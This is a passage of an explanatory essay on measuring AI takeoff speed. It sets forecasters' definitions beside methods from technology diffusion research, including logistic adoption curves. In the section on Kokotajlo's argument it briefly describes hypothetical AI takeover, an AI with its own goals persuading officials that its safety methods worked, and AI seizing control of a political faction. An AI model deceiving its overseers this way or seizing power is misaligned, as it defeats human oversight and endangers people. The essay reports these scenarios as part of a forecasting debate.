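# Measuring the speed of AI takeoff with the methods used to measure technology diffusion

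## What are AI takeoff and technology diffusion, and what does it take to measure their speed?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that can do, or does, nearly all the work people do. Forecasters' estimates of how long it will take range from months to decades. Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology over time among those who could use it. Economists have measured it since the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn across American states, and marketing and energy researchers have since studied it extensively. Measuring how fast any technology is arriving, including AI, first requires deciding what to count, and that decision can change the answer by decades.

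### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The words "can do, or does" in the definition cover both capability takeoff, which is measured by what AI systems are able to do, and impact takeoff, which is measured by what AI changes in the world, above all in the economy. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system that could do the work of every tax accountant in the country. A capability measure would include all of that work as soon as the system was finished, but an impact measure would not change until firms bought the system, tax authorities accepted its returns and clients stopped using their accountants.

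Much of the disagreement over dates comes from confusing the arrival of an AI capability with its economic effects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast economic change. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

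The two speeds can also diverge for a more basic reason than slow adoption by customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a narrow capability, useful for improving AI algorithms, from a broad capability, useful for producing everything else. Better algorithms raise the narrow capability, which speeds up the search for still better algorithms. That loop can accelerate while the broad capability, and with it economic output, does not. For example, an AI might design excellent training runs but be unable to run a hospital ward. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that very capable systems might help with their own deployment and so close the gap. Forecasters dispute how tightly the two speeds are coupled, so it seems unwise to choose a unit of measurement that assumes an answer.

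### The vocabulary of diffusion

*Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) defines diffusion as taking place within a population and a geography of potential adopters. The adopter share is the fraction of potential adopters who use the technology at all. For payment cards, it is the share of people with a card. Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses the technology, such as the number of payments each cardholder makes. Economists call these the extensive margin and the intensive margin.

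Multiplying the two gives card payments per person, the example Comin and Mestieri (2013) use in *Technology Diffusion*. They also explain why counting only adopters is misleading. A firm counts as an adopter whether one worker uses a new tool or every worker does.

American payment habits show that how often people use a technology can change much more than the share of people who use it. The average US consumer made 16 credit card payments a month in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026), up from eight in 2016, according to Digital Transactions' *Fed Payments Diary* (2026). Well over half of American adults already had a credit card in 2016, so new cardholders alone cannot explain the doubling, and people must also have used their cards more. Over the same years, cash payments fell from 14 a month to six, yet 81% of consumers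 had still used cash in the previous 30 days. Tracking only the share of cash users would have missed most of the decline.

The ceiling is the level at which a technology stops spreading, and it need not be 100% or the same everywhere. Grubler and colleagues cite 2009 figures of 1.2 to 1.3 mobile phones per person in Finland and Sweden but only around 0.85 in the United States and Japan. The American market was nearly full if its ceiling was 0.85, but only about two-thirds of the way there if it was heading for the Nordic level. The United States and Japan have since passed one mobile subscription per person, so 0.85 was not their ceiling, though it could easily have been mistaken for one in 2009. The ceiling is even harder to estimate for AI, because nobody knows what full use would look like.

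Finally, a stock is an amount in place at a date, such as all the cars on the road, and a flow is an amount per period, such as the cars sold this year. When regulators required catalytic converters in American cars, within less than a year every new car had one. The stock changed only as fast as people scrapped old cars. Grubler and colleagues estimate that converters took 10 years to reach 80% of the fleet and 20 years to reach 98%. The measured length of this transition therefore ranges from under a year to 20 years, depending on whether one measures the flow or the stock.

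### The chain from invention to output

A technology passes from invention to a usable product, then to adoption, reorganised work and finally measured output in the national accounts. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, describes most of this sequence for AI. In the slides, large language models are the invention and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adoption is when individuals build simple apps with AI, and adaptation comes later, when people change what they do because the tool exists. Narayanan stresses the gap between invention and product, because people cannot tell from tests of a model whether a product built on it is useful.

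Electric power is the case that economists know best, and each link took its own time.

Electric lighting took about three years to go from invention to product. Thomas Edison built small lighting systems in 1879 and opened the first commercial central power station in the United States, at Pearl Street in New York, in September 1882. The station began with 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Adoption was far slower. *The System Builders*, a historian's lecture slides, reports that 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907 and 34.7% in 1920. By the 1940 census, 78.7% of occupied homes had electric light. Slow starts like this are common. Grubler and colleagues cite a study in which 16 energy technologies took an average of 22 years after first regular commercial production to reach 2.5% of their potential users.

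Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came once firms redesigned production around electricity, a history that *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economist Paul David. With a motor on each machine, a factory no longer had to arrange its floor around a drive shaft. According to Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across manufacturing trailed first adoption by two to four decades.

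AI has moved along the early links much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, since a product delivered over the internet needs no wiring. Work has been reorganised more slowly. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes between AI that helps with single tasks, AI that takes tasks over, and workflows that firms rebuild around AI. Help with single tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a document, still dominates. It spreads quickly because nobody has to redesign anything, but its effect is limited for the same reason. A report that takes an hour less to write may still wait a week for approval. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT Enterprise, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". The study covers one product and leaves out tools that firms build for themselves, where the deeper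 changes may be happening.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* gives a good reason to expect the later links to take less time than the decades they took with electrification. Electrification often required new buildings and the replacement of machinery that still had years of use left, whereas a team can try a new workflow with AI agents cheaply and drop it if it fails. But cheap experiments don't reduce the delays from liability, regulatory approval or labour opposition, which are part of Sarma and colleagues' case for slow diffusion. Electrification is evidence that such delays occur, but a poor guide to how long they will last for AI.

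A technology can therefore have nearly completed one link and barely started the next, so its measured speed depends on which link is being measured.

### Five parts of a measurement

To measure speed, a researcher has to fix five things. The first is the quantity that changes, such as the share of homes with electricity. The second is the population in which it changes, such as all homes, farms only, one country or the world. The third and fourth are the marks at which timing starts and ends. The fifth is a rule for reading the data, because data have gaps and fluctuate. For example, 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907 and 16% had it in 1912. A straight line between the two figures reaches 10% in 1908, but a researcher who waits for the first recorded figure above 10% would date the crossing to 1912.

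Electric cars in Norway are a convenient test case. Fortune (2025) reported that they made up 2.8% of new car sales in 2012, 82% in 2023 and 89% in 2024. The European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *Norway Hits 98% EV Share as Europe Enters 2026 Policy Era* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 95.9%. Electric cars were 31.78% of all cars on the road in early December 2025, according to the news site MojaNorwegia, whose figure comes from the same Norwegian road federation that counts the sales. The starting measurement is the time from 2012 until electric cars made up 90% of new sales in Norway over a full calendar year, which is 13 years. The table changes one part of this measurement at a time and keeps the other four fixed.

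| Part changed | New choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of all cars on the road | Not there yet; about 32% after 13 years |
| Population | Any other major national car market | None had got there by 2024, when Norway led them all with 89% |
| Start mark | The first electric cars on the road, in the 19th century | Well over a century |
| End mark | 80% of new sales | 11 years at most |
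| Rule for reading the data | A single month is enough | Probably 12 years, since a year that averages 89% almost certainly has months above 90% |

These are all correct answers, but to different questions, so comparing them directly is misleading.

Energy scholars have had this argument. In 2016 Benjamin Sovacool collected cases of rapid energy transitions to show that change need not take generations. Grubler and colleagues replied that Sovacool had measured only up to a market share of 25%, where the historical studies measured up to 50%, and that this alone had halved the times. One of the cases was Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol or ethanol. Measured by new purchases, the transition was almost complete in 2009, when flex-fuel cars made up about 90% of them. But they were only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and the Brazilian ethanol they burned supplied 18% of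 the energy used in road transport, a measure by which the transition had barely begun.

Comparisons between AI and older technologies run the same risk. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI, the internet, the personal computer and electricity by the number of years since each began. It notes that its series measure different assets and prices, and that their growth rates do not give a common estimate of how fast a technology transforms an economy.

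### Time for warning and response

People who forecast takeoff speed mostly want to know how long governments, firms and the public will have after the first clear sign of takeoff before it is too late to respond.

The total length of a takeoff is an unreliable guide to how much time is left at any point in it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff on an index of capability that runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the index and about three on the second. An observer who waits for the halfway mark before acting has therefore used up about five-sixths of the time. Progress speeds up because the model assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing and that the most capable AI makes research ten times as fast as the AI at the start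 of the index does with the same computing power. Nobody has observed this tenfold speedup, and a smaller one would spread the progress more evenly.

A measure's place in the chain also affects how much warning it gives. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security policy respond to evidence of capability, because a dangerous capability can do harm long before most firms adopt AI. Labour and education policy can wait for evidence from the economy, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. In 2024 planning exercises, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined human-level AI and how much lead time they thought they had.

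How often measurements are taken also matters. The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly assessment published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year because AI had advanced. On the modelled path above, a yearly statistic would yield only one or two readings during the entire takeoff, and quite possibly none in its last three months.

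## How have AI forecasters turned takeoff speed into a number?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early definition of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured the time from the arrival of human-level AI to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. According to the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

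The start of Bostrom's interval is hard to date because AI does not reach human level at every skill at once. If a researcher waits until AI matches people at its weakest skill, AI may already be far ahead at others, and the measured takeoff will be short. Starting at the first skill where AI catches up gives a much longer takeoff. The interval also leaves out the period before human-level AI, when weaker systems might already have changed the economy a great deal.

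### Christiano's output test

Another approach uses growth in the world economy instead of the arrival of human-level AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test that many forecasters have since adopted. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise.

Even a slow takeoff, in which output doubles in four years, would require average growth of about 19% a year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double.

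Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks economic output is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. He expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody usually builds it first. AI that can make the economy grow 50% in a year should therefore arrive before AI that can make it grow 100%, probably some years earlier. AI Impacts looked through economic history for exceptions to this pattern. One period it points to falls between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but any estimate of output for that period is very rough.

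The test uses a statistic that governments already collect, and it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. But it gives a yes or no rather than a length of time, and the answer can come very late, because nobody can call a takeoff fast until output has doubled within a year.

### Davidson's count of tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, considered measuring takeoff by the years it takes annual economic growth to rise from 5% to 30%. Because bottlenecks might hold back output long after AI capabilities had exploded, Davidson instead measured the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

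Cognitive tasks are any parts of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely, so they include some of a plumber's work. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to AI and could do so within a year by making it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task, so a capable system that is too expensive to run widely does not qualify.

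Davidson calls the 20% starting mark fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless vehicles could be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so 20% corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year. In 2023, Davidson estimated from the size of the AI market that AI was below 1%.

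Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) developers need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, with a plausible range of 10 to 100 million times. The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows. A simple calculation gives a takeoff of eight years if people do all the research. An economic model in which AI takes over a growing share of the research gives about five years. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, the median takeoff was about three years.

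| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own range, from about four months to 20 years, is wider than the model's because the model leaves out some sudden jumps in capability, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it. Quoting only the three-year median therefore makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Sarma and colleagues add that the results depend mostly on how quickly and how far AI can automate research, which is very uncertain. They also say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model.

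Takeoff is also shorter if human-level AI is easy to train. The distance between AI that does a fifth of tasks and AI that does them all is then smaller, because it cannot exceed the total distance from today's AI to AI that does every task. Developers can also cross it faster, because their largest training runs will still be using a small fraction of the world's AI chips, and they can raise that fraction quickly. Davidson calculates that, without any help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold distance takes about eight years, while a 100-fold distance takes two or three.

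Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. Davidson's simulation had a median date of 2043 for human-level AI, and its three-year takeoff averages over many futures in which training proves very hard. Someone who now expects human-level AI within a year or two should probably expect a takeoff shorter than three years.

The result also depends on which tasks are counted. For AI research tasks alone, meaning work on software and hardware, the median is longer, at 4.3 years. Research is supposed to be easier to automate, so AI reaches the 20% mark there sooner and the measurement starts earlier.

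Davidson's measure of takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, at human-level AI. Davidson's best guess is that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, because human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold. He therefore expects takeoff to last about three years by his own definition and less than one by Bostrom's.

### The AI Futures Project's interval

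The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff speed as the time between two AI milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Much AI research is software engineering, so AI this capable would speed up work on its own successors. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

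*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's estimate that this takes 1.5 years at full speed, which means that no regulation slows the company and that it divides its computing power in the usual way between customers, safety and making AI more capable. Gan's calculations show how much can depend on this estimate. In one scenario, safety research would need at least 17.2 months, nearly the whole takeoff, to bring the danger from the final system under a proposed limit, even if it used all of the company's computing power.

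The Automated Coder is easy to define but hard to observe, because no company will dismiss its engineers to test whether it could do without them. The group first estimated when it would arrive from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and have also tried using revenue.

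The AI Futures Project's expected dates have moved later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The latest and largest change came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an intermediate milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates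 AI models, which they took to mean that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

These are forecasts of dates, and takeoff could start sooner without being shorter. Together, though, they imply a good chance that an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field will arrive less than a year after one that can replace researchers.

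A modest error about the pace of progress can considerably change the forecast length of a takeoff. *AI 2027* depicted full coding automation and superintelligence both arriving in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

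### One history of capability, two economies

An invented example shows how much the results of these definitions can differ. Suppose that at the start of year 1, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and that by the end of year 4 it could readily automate all of them. In scenario A, firms adopt AI as it improves. In scenario B, firms barely change how they work for three years, and AI companies keep their strongest systems for their own research. Output starts at 100 in both scenarios, after a long period of 3% annual growth.

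| Year | Growth in A | Output in A | Growth in B | Output in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 144 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 50% | 217 | 20% | 131 |
| 5 | 100% | 433 | 100% | 262 |

In both scenarios, year 5 is the first year in which output doubles. In A, output has already grown 2.17-fold over the previous four years (1.05 × 1.10 × 1.25 × 1.50), so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. In B, it has grown only 1.31-fold over those four years (1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.20), so takeoff is fast.

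Both takeoffs last exactly four years by Davidson's measure, because it counts what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone uses it. The AI Futures Project's interval would also be the same in both scenarios, since it depends only on capability.

At the end of year 3, a finance minister in scenario A has just seen growth of 25% and can hardly doubt that something unusual is happening. A minister in B has seen three years of ordinary growth, although AI can by then do far more than the 20% of tasks it could do at the start. A government in B that tracked only output would have very little warning, and one that tracked only capability could not tell which of the two economies it was in.

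Output can also follow the same path when AI capabilities differ. Suppose growth is the same as in A, but AI reaches the 20% mark six years earlier and hardly anyone uses it. Davidson's measure rises from four years to ten, while takeoff remains slow by Christiano's test.

Small differences in growth can also change the result of Christiano's test. If growth in A were 20% in year 3 and 40% in year 4, output would grow only 1.94-fold over the four years, so the takeoff would be fast. Christiano also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles over two. The original scenario A has a slow takeoff on the first test but a fast one on this longer version, because output triples over years 4 and 5 after growing only about 1.67-fold in the eight years before them.

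### Kokotajlo's objection to output

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that world output is the wrong thing to watch. The argument has four premises:

1. What matters most in forecasting AI is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.
2. Advances in AI capability would cause both the point of no return and any great acceleration in output.
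3. Different capabilities may cause each of them, and each may take a different length of time to follow.
4. There are many plausible ways for the point of no return to come first.

The time to act could therefore run out while output is still growing normally. Kokotajlo does not claim that this will happen. The point of no return could also come when growth speeds up, or years afterward, and he sees this uncertainty as a reason not to use one as a stand-in for the other.

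Kokotajlo bases the second premise on a lack of rival technologies. He considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thinks none of them is likely to make the world economy grow much faster within twenty years.

The third and fourth premises are plausible partly because of cost. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces in millions of jobs to transform the economy, but one very capable system might be enough to gain control of a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with goals of its own might need even less, if it could persuade officials that the safety methods used on it had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Governments might also keep the best AI to themselves during a cold war, so that it never reached the market.

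Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, disputed this history, using the population of the United Kingdom as a rough guide to growth. The population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, so growth was speeding up during the conquests. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent was weaker than he had thought, and agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first.

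The essay answers three other objections. One is that every stand-in for the point of no return is imperfect, and output is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of the right thing. He proposes to call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- smaller failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophe;
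- the most important AI systems differ from one another;
- many people are worried about the risks;
- several projects share the lead;
- the world has already become strange and fast-changing.

These conditions describe what makes a takeoff easier or harder to survive, but they do not give its speed. Kokotajlo gives good reasons to doubt output as a warning sign, but nobody could time a takeoff using his replacement, the point of no return, because people might not recognise it even after it had passed.

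A second objection is that major commercial uses of AI should still come before the point of no return, so forecasters could watch the value of AI companies instead of output. Kokotajlo agrees that their value would be a much better guide, because investors can respond to what they expect AI to do.

The last and strongest objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so AI should speed up the economy at least somewhat before it becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that this much automation might already be enough for a takeover.

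In Davidson's model, automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of about 1.2 to 2. Spread over four years, that would add roughly 5 to 19 percentage points to annual growth, which would be easy to notice. But the gain appears only if firms use the AI. Whether growth provides any warning therefore depends on how long firms take to deploy AI compared with how long a dangerous system takes to do harm, and evidence about what AI can do is not enough to make that comparison.

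### Do capability and impact move together?

Christiano thinks AI capabilities and their economic effects stay fairly close together. In reply to Kokotajlo, he has argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies will have time to deploy each generation and speed up the economy before a much better one arrives.

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a 2021 debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast takeoff. In Christiano's picture, investment and capability rise continuously, and the economy has already been growing extremely fast for several years when human-level AI arrives. Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change, and in his main scenario growth stays at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano's test would give no result for such a takeoff, because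 nobody would be left to record the year in which output doubled.

Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic skeptics, who may accept that human-level AI is close but expect the economy to absorb it slowly. Some of these skeptics think the economic transformation will come in the 2040s or later.

Yudkowsky and the economic skeptics disagree about almost everything that matters for policy, but both expect fairly ordinary economic growth for now. Another year of 3% growth would be some evidence against Christiano's view, but it wouldn't show which of the other two is right. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about AI capability and about how quickly a capable system could do damage without relying on the wider economy.

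*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds two dates to those of capability and impact: the point of no return and the date when AIs are visibly in charge. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, but still thinks the point of no return could come that year.

Christiano's expectations now fit poorly with his 2018 picture. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. The world economy could hardly complete a four-year doubling before then. To do so after three years of growth at about 3% a year, it would have to grow by about 83% in the fourth.

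## How do researchers measure speed from a count of adopters?

Most researchers who study older technologies start with the share of potential adopters who have adopted the technology. That share tends to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. The steepness of this S-shaped curve gives a speed that researchers can compare across technologies. They can work from finished records, whereas every definition of AI takeoff speed depends on at least one event that has not happened yet, such as world output doubling within a year.

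### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in some American states had switched to hybrid seed a decade before farmers in others. Hybrids, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines of corn, yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn (Griliches 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*). Iowa's farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrids in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Georgia's farmers did not plant 10% of theirs with hybrids until about 1948.

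To compare the states, Griliches reduced each one's record to three numbers by fitting a logistic curve, which biologists had already used to describe the growth of populations:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

P(t) is the share at time t, and L is the ceiling. The midpoint, t₀, is the date when the share reaches half its ceiling and rises fastest. The speed parameter, k, determines how steep the curve is. While the share is far below the ceiling, it multiplies by about e^k each year, so with a k of 0.8 it more than doubles annually.

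The 10–90 time follows from rearranging the formula:

P / (L − P) = e^(k(t − t₀))

When the share is at 10% of its ceiling, the left side is 1/9, so k(t − t₀) is −ln 9. At 90% of the ceiling, the left side is 9, so k(t − t₀) is ln 9. The share therefore takes 2 ln 9 / k = ln 81 / k ≈ 4.4 / k to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Climbing from 1% to 50% takes about 5% longer, and Grubler and colleagues treat the two times as equal when they compare studies that use different start and end points.

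Iowa's k of 1.02 gives a 10–90 time of 4.3 years, and Louisiana's k of 0.45 gives 9.8 years. But these are the times taken to go from 10% to 90% of each state's own ceiling, which Griliches put at 100% of acreage in Iowa and 53% in Louisiana. At the midpoint a logistic curve rises by kL/4 a year, where L is the ceiling, so hybrids were gaining about 25 percentage points of acreage a year in Iowa and six in Louisiana. Iowa was a little over twice as fast by 10–90 time and more than four times as fast by percentage points gained per year.

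A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no start date. Griliches used the year each area passed 10% adoption as its start, and compared it with the year hybrids first clearly beat older varieties in local yield trials. Ranking the areas by either date gave nearly the same order, and farmers typically reached 10% about two years after the successful trials. This suggests Southern farmers were late largely because nobody had bred good hybrids for their region before the mid-1940s. Similarly, low use of AI in a profession might mean that no suitable product exists yet, not that its members are slow to accept one.

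Once hybrids were available, they spread fastest where they raised profits most. Edwin Mansfield found a similar pattern in a 1961 study of how 12 innovations, including the diesel locomotive, spread among large firms in four industries. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, reports that it typically took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation. Profitability and the cost of the equipment accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in speed.

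Mansfield counted the firms that had adopted a technology, whereas Griliches measured the acreage planted with hybrid seed. Almost no farmer planted a whole crop with hybrid seed on the first try, so acreage reflects both the share of farmers who had adopted it and how much each one used. A count of firms reflects only the share of adopters, and full use can come much later. Mansfield later studied 30 railways that adopted diesel locomotives, and over 70% of them took more than eight years to switch completely. The logistic curve also describes adopter shares better than total use.

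### Why adoption follows an S-shape

Comin and Mestieri describe several theories that produce an S-shaped curve. One is the epidemic model, in which people adopt a technology after hearing about it from existing users. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to spread the word, and slow at the end because there are few people left to hear it. If a non-user's chance of adopting this year is proportional to the share of people who have already adopted, the curve is exactly logistic. Mansfield used a model of this kind, in which imitation was stronger when an innovation was cheaper or more profitable.

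In a probit model, everyone may know about the technology from the start, but they differ in how much it would cost or benefit them. Suppose the price of an AI tool for law firms falls steadily. A few firms with the most to gain buy it while it is expensive, most buy it at mid-range prices, and a few wait until it is very cheap. If the firms' gains follow a bell curve, the share of firms that have adopted the tool follows an S-curve over time.

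Other theories rely on herding, in which people copy those who chose before them, or on a technology becoming more respectable as more people use it.

These theories can fit the same data but give different forecasts. If the price of the legal tool stopped falling, adoption would stop in the probit model but continue in the epidemic model, because people would still be hearing about the tool. Griliches's evidence is compatible with both. Profit explains much of why hybrids spread faster in some places than in others, but farmers who try a new seed on a small plot first are also learning whether it works.

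Metcalfe adds that imitation normally produces a logistic curve, but may not if the product improves or the ceiling rises during adoption. A good logistic fit is therefore weak evidence of why people are adopting a technology, and a poor fit doesn't rule out imitation.

### Typical speeds

For decades, most studies covered one technology in one or a few countries, which made it hard to tell what speed was normal. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) used the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset, which contains 5,990 national time series for 130 technologies in 228 countries. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and kept the 1,750 with a close enough fit and a plausible speed. The median k was 0.16, which corresponds to a 10–90 time of 27.5 years.

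Newer technologies spread faster. The median k rises from 0.10 for the oldest technology in the dataset (on sale from 1743) to 0.61 for the newest (2011), so the 10–90 time falls from 44 years to 7.2. *Technological progress at national level* (2025), which analyses 27 technology datasets, also finds that speeds have increased, especially for information technology. It also finds that countries that adopt a technology early often do so more slowly than those that follow, so a speed measured in one country may not apply to another.

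Extending this trend to a technology of the 2020s would be risky. Among the HATCH series with a known date, at least three-quarters are for technologies first sold in or before 1936, and speeds vary more widely among the recent ones. Greene and colleagues also warn that the older technologies in the dataset may tend to be more complex, because people have kept better records of minor inventions recently. That would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

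Technologies also spread faster if they are small, cheap and short-lived, and use little material relative to their value. The table shows other traits associated with speed, with 10–90 times calculated from the median k for each group.

| Trait | Faster group | Slower group |
|---|---|---|
| Need for customisation | Standardised: 23 years | Customised: 40 years |
| Complexity | Simple: 23 years | Complex: 37 years |
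| Older technology | Replaces nothing: 20 years | Replaces something: 34 years |
| Main adopters | Individuals: 20 years | Both individuals and firms: 37 years |
| Feedstock, such as fuel | Not needed: 26 years | Needed: 37 years |

Greene and colleagues found that technologies that replaced an earlier one spread more slowly than those with no predecessor, the opposite of what they had expected. Technologies for individuals spread faster than those for firms, but more slowly when the researchers compared technologies of similar size and cost.

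No combination of a technology's traits explains more than 32% of the variation in adoption speed. The characteristics of countries explain even less. A government's capacity to carry out policy accounts for about 2%, and national spending on research has no clear relationship with speed. An AI chatbot is standardised and is sold directly to individuals, most of whom need no new equipment to use it. These traits suggest rapid adoption, but a forecast based on them would leave out most of what has made technologies spread quickly or slowly.

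Greene and colleagues dropped every curve with a k above 1, which means a 10–90 time of less than 4.4 years, because such speeds might be implausible. This rule would have excluded Griliches's curve for Iowa, which has a k of 1.02. Their results therefore cannot show how often a technology has spread through a country in three or four years, which is what many people want to know about AI.

HATCH also covers only technologies that succeeded enough for someone to publish data on them. Its series measure different things, including market share, annual production, installed capacity and numbers of units, so 27.5 years is not strictly a typical time for adopters to accumulate.

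### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Griliches estimated each ceiling by eye. He plotted a state's data on graph paper that turns a logistic curve into a straight line if the ceiling is right, and tried different ceilings until the points lined up. He then discarded the data below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling, where small errors matter most, and used the rest to estimate the other two parameters. This worked well in Iowa, where the switch to hybrids was over, but nobody can do the same for a technology that has only just begun to spread.

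Suppose two technologies both have a k of 0.8, and therefore a 10–90 time of 5.5 years. Technology A eventually levels off at 40% of the population and reaches its midpoint at year 4. Technology B eventually reaches everyone, and its midpoint is at year 5.15.

| Year | Share using A | Share using B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 28.5% |
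| 8 | 38% | 91% |

A survey with a margin of error of three percentage points could not reliably tell them apart before year 4, when A is already halfway to its ceiling. More frequent surveys would help only a little. Well before the midpoint, the formula is approximately

P(t) ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

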